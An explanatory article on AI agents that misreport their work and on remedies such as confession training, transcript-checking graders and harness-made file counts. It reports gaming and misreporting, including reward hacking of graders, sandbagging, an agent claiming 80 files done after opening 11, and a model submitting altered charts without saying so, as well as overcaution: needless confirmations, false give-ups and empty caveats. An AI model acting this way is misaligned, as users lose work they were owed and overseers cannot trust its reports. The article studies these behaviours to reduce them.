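*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. But once the model has cheated, it can easily write a true confession by pointing to the cheat, and a grader can easily check it.

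An example with invented numbers shows why the separation matters. Suppose the confession grader accepts a true admission 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time. The table gives the average total reward after the agent cheats.

| | Model admits the cheat | Model denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| An admission forfeits the reward for the answer | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

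Separate rewards for the answer and the confession change the model's best option from denying a cheat to admitting it. But the model still has an incentive to cheat, because a cheating answer earns a reward of 0.5 and an honest one earns only 0.1. OpenAI accepts this and presents confessions as a way to find bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

OpenAI tested this argument fairly directly by training the model on word-count tasks with a grader that was bad at counting, and using the same grader for the model's confessions. The model learned to fool the grader about its answers, which became less accurate. Its confessions still became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every violation. This is encouraging, though few faults are easier to admit and check than a wrong word count.

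#### Error rates and limits

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of answers. OpenAI's definition counts all answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about one in 18 if it misbehaved in 80% of answers, and more than one in five if it misbehaved in 20%.

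OpenAI attributes most of the misses to confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If so, most weren't deliberate, but unintentional misses are still a problem in file reviews, where an agent may no longer have any record of what it skipped.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the behaviour as a failure and less likely to say only that it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, its confessions changed little, so the training doesn't seem to have taught it to confess to everything. Results on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) appeared to get worse. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to avoid a score that would have stopped its deployment.

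The team that developed the method also ran this follow-up, so it isn't an independent replication. In many of the tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's reasoning text, but those tests mostly looked for the influence of hints and biases, which a confession isn't designed to reveal. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may honestly answer what it is asked in a confession but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

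A confession helps users only if someone requests it and shows it to them. An easy substitute is to ask the agent afterwards whether it completed all the instructions. In Greenblatt's experience, this was often enough to get the truth.

### Graders that see the transcript

In the earlier contract review, where the agent read 30 of 50 contracts, a grader with the transcript could count the ones it opened.

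Designers also choose whether the grader scores a whole attempt or each step. Smyth and colleagues give WebRL as an example of a method whose grader can inspect the full record of an attempt but returns a single score. A high score reinforces a false claim along with the good work, and a score of 0 would discourage the 30 useful readings as well as the false claim. AgentPRM scores individual steps, and a grader like that could reward each reading and penalise the sentence that misreports them.

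More detailed scoring doesn't make agents' reports more accurate if the grader can't check them against the evidence, so access to evidence matters more than the number of scores. If an agent writes "I reviewed all 50 contracts" when it hasn't, a grader that sees only this final message might give it full marks as a clear and helpful conclusion. Even a grader with the transcript would favour the false claim if it scored each step by how much it contributed to apparent success.

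Smyth and colleagues argue for transcript evidence but don't test it. The Codex training comes closest to a test, because OpenAI must have had some record of the agent's actions to penalise results inconsistent with them. But OpenAI changed the tasks at the same time, so the rise from 15% to 85% doesn't show how much the comparison with actions contributed. The experiment with two copies of a model that was proposed earlier to find the cause of overclaiming would also settle this.

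A grader needs to use the transcript well, not just have access to it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a plain question caught 60% of unfaithful claims and a claim-by-claim check caught 87%. If a grader performed the same way in training, the plain question would only just reach the 60% break-even point in the example above, while the claim-by-claim check would comfortably exceed it. Both detection rates might fall during training, since the agent would learn to make the kinds of false claim that the grader misses.

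### Prompts that ask about scope and gaps

Users can't retrain a model, but they can ask it to list what it didn't do. The evidence suggests this helps but often isn't enough. In the MCAIR experiments, instructions to report limitations truthfully cut unfaithful reports by about a third for one model and by more than half for the other. Every OverclaimBench prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, but four in five incomplete reviews were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues didn't test agents without that request, so the request may have helped somewhat.

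A request for honesty can fail when other instructions in the prompt conflict with it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images, partly because some prompts had strict format requirements, such as "Only output an integer". The model followed the format instead of declining to answer. Guo and colleagues also found that agents disclosed more failures once they no longer had to answer in a fixed format. A company that needs an integer for its database could, with little extra work, add a second field for reporting problems.

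### Explicit completion criteria

A clear criterion should make it harder for an agent to call partial work finished. But an agent may satisfy the wording of the criterion and ignore the rest of the task. *Why do models task game*, a post about why models take actions that only look like completing a task, describes one such case.

DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a program draw charts in under 150 milliseconds. A script measured the time and checked whether the charts still looked the same. The model was told to submit the change if it met the time limit, and otherwise to undo the work and leave the proposal as a draft. Most models succeed about one time in three.

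In one run, the model produced one version that took 224 milliseconds and left the output unchanged, and another that took 143 milliseconds but matched the original output only 7.7% of the time. It submitted the faster one. In its reasoning text, it argued that the instructions didn't explicitly require the output to match, although it had earlier undone two changes because their output didn't match. When it described the change, it gave the faster time but didn't mention that the charts were altered.

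The model did this in only 2 of 77 runs, so the case is an example of how a criterion can fail but doesn't show how often criteria fail. Requiring both the speed and matching charts would have removed the excuse, but it might not have changed the outcome, because models in the post also ignored explicit instructions to undo their work.

The criterion also gave no credit for a partial improvement. The safe version was about 16% faster than the original, but the instructions required the model to discard it. The post found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about partial credit, oversight and the grader's capability affect whether it games a task. So it is worth testing a third option, such as "If you only get part of the way, submit what you have and state the time you reached."

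### Reports that carry their evidence

OpenAI trained Codex to link its report to the files it changed and the commands it ran. A user who reads "all tests pass" can open the output of the test command, which makes checking quicker. OpenAI didn't measure whether the links reduced false claims or whether users opened them.

Links in a report help a reader check the work an agent did, but they are poor at revealing work it skipped. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user asked Claude Code to check and fix 80 files. The agent opened only 11, but it said that all 80 were done and wrote a full report to support this. If the report had linked to those 11 files, a reader could have followed every link and found nothing wrong.

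If the report had listed all 80 files, each with a link to the step in which the agent opened it, 69 links would have been missing. The agent could still fill those gaps with false links, so it would be safer for the harness to make the list. The program in OverclaimBench already compiles such a list. A coding tool could add a line such as "opened 11 of 80 files" to every report without any input from the agent.

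Such a count would not show how carefully the agent read, and it works better for files than for phone calls or judgements. It would also give agents a reason to open every file and read only one line. Even so, with a count, the user in Russell's case would have known at once that something was wrong.

### A second party that checks the result

The telecom tasks in tau2-bench suggest that an outside check can help agents report more accurately. In these tasks, the simulated customer can test the phone. Advani labelled 3% of the failures as false successes, far below the airline and retail rates, and 79% as honest failures.

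Labelling problems can't account for the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, telecom's share would rise only to 21%, less than half the airline figure of 45%. The customer's ability to check is a natural explanation.

Verification in this sense may not make the agent more honest. Advani's labels depend on the closing message, so they don't capture false claims that are corrected before the conversation ends. The agent could be making as many false claims as it does in airline tasks. The user would still benefit, but only while the company kept the check in place.

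There are other possible explanations. Transferring a customer to a human counts as an honest failure, so if telecom tasks lead to more transfers, the share of honest failures would rise even if nobody could check anything. An agent that tells customers how to change a setting on their own phones also has fewer occasions to claim that it changed something itself. Running the same telecom tasks with a customer who can't see whether the phone works would help to separate these explanations.

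A second agent can check the work in the customer's place, provided that it examines the result and not just the report. Greenblatt's reviewing agents sometimes believed a confident write-up, and a reviewer that tries the repaired program is harder to mislead than one that only reads about the repair. Dividing work among agents does not verify it. In the subagent experiment by Smyth and colleagues, 83% to 100% of incomplete delegated reviews, depending on the model, did not disclose that they were incomplete.

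### What these remedies cost

#### Hedging and giving up

An agent that earns reward for admitting failure may start to admit failures that haven't happened. Suppose 5% of a company's tasks are impossible, and the agent correctly says so for 85% of them. If it also wrongly gives up on 5% of the possible tasks, the share of its admissions that are correct is

$$\frac{0.85\times 0.05}{0.85\times 0.05+0.05\times 0.95}=\frac{0.0425}{0.09}\approx 47\%.$$

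More than half of the time, the agent would be turning down work it could have done. OpenAI published the 85% for Codex without a matching figure for possible tasks. The AbstentionBench score has the same weakness. It is the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

Graders that check claims can also cause hedging. Yang and colleagues' detector would wrongly flag about one in eight entirely faithful reports. If an agent lost reward for each false flag, it would learn to avoid true statements that are hard to prove, or to surround them with caveats. Users have trouble finding the caveat that matters when a report contains many.

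#### Needless questions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a deceptive behaviour, which OpenAI had earlier observed in GPT-5.1. But asking fewer questions can also be a problem. In a test of health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2. It gave more precise answers when it already had enough information, but did worse at seeking information that might be missing.

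One response is to let the people who deploy an agent decide when it must ask for confirmation. For work on a computer, OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow a fixed policy on high-risk actions and a separate confirmation policy that developers can adjust. A bank could require the agent to ask before every transfer, while someone sorting holiday photos could let it work without asking. This leaves the decision to people who know how much harm a mistake would do, though they still have to choose sensibly.

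A model can also keep working too long without lying. When a coding task didn't match the code GPT-5.2 was working on, the model tended to write the entire missing program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, since the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. But a user who had opened the wrong folder would probably have preferred a one-line message about the mismatch.

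#### Slower and more expensive work

A confession takes extra text, and having a second agent repeat a review roughly doubles the price, so developers and customers both have reasons to economise. Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, told Nolan that developers push models to be concise because long responses cost more, and that models pushed too far quietly do less than they were asked. After users complained that Claude Code had become lazy, Anthropic said that an attempt to make its model more concise was one of several causes. An instruction to be brief should therefore make clear that it applies to the report and not to the work.

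Checks that need no model, such as a program that counts the files an agent opened, are the cheapest. It makes sense to run them on every task and reserve a second reviewer for payments, deletions and other work where an undetected failure would cost more than the review.

#### Models that learn to sound candid

If graders reward admissions, a model may learn to write sentences that sound like admissions but disclose nothing specific. For example, "My review may not have been exhaustive" is true of almost any review. OverclaimBench wouldn't penalise an agent for adding that sentence to a complete review, because it assesses disclosure only when files are missing.

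Suppose two hypothetical agents each leave files unread in 68% of their reviews, about the rate in OverclaimBench. Agent A mentions unread files in 95% of its reports, whether or not it read everything, so the mention doesn't help readers tell which reviews are incomplete. Agent B's mentions are more informative because it admits to unread files in 60% of its incomplete reviews and wrongly suggests them in only 5% of its complete ones.

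| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews with no admission | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that files are unread, given an admission | 68% | 96% |
| Chance that files are unread, given no admission | 68% | 47% |

The user learns nothing from A's stock caveat, because the chance that files are unread is 68% with or without it. B misses many gaps, but when it admits one, the user has good reason to check. A would still appear far more honest than B if a judge accepted A's caveat as an admission.

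A fair test would count both caveats on complete work and missing caveats on incomplete work as errors. Graders could also require details, such as "I read 74 of the 240 proofs, and these are the other 166." An agent that repeated that sentence on every task would usually be wrong, but a grader that never checked the list would still reward it.
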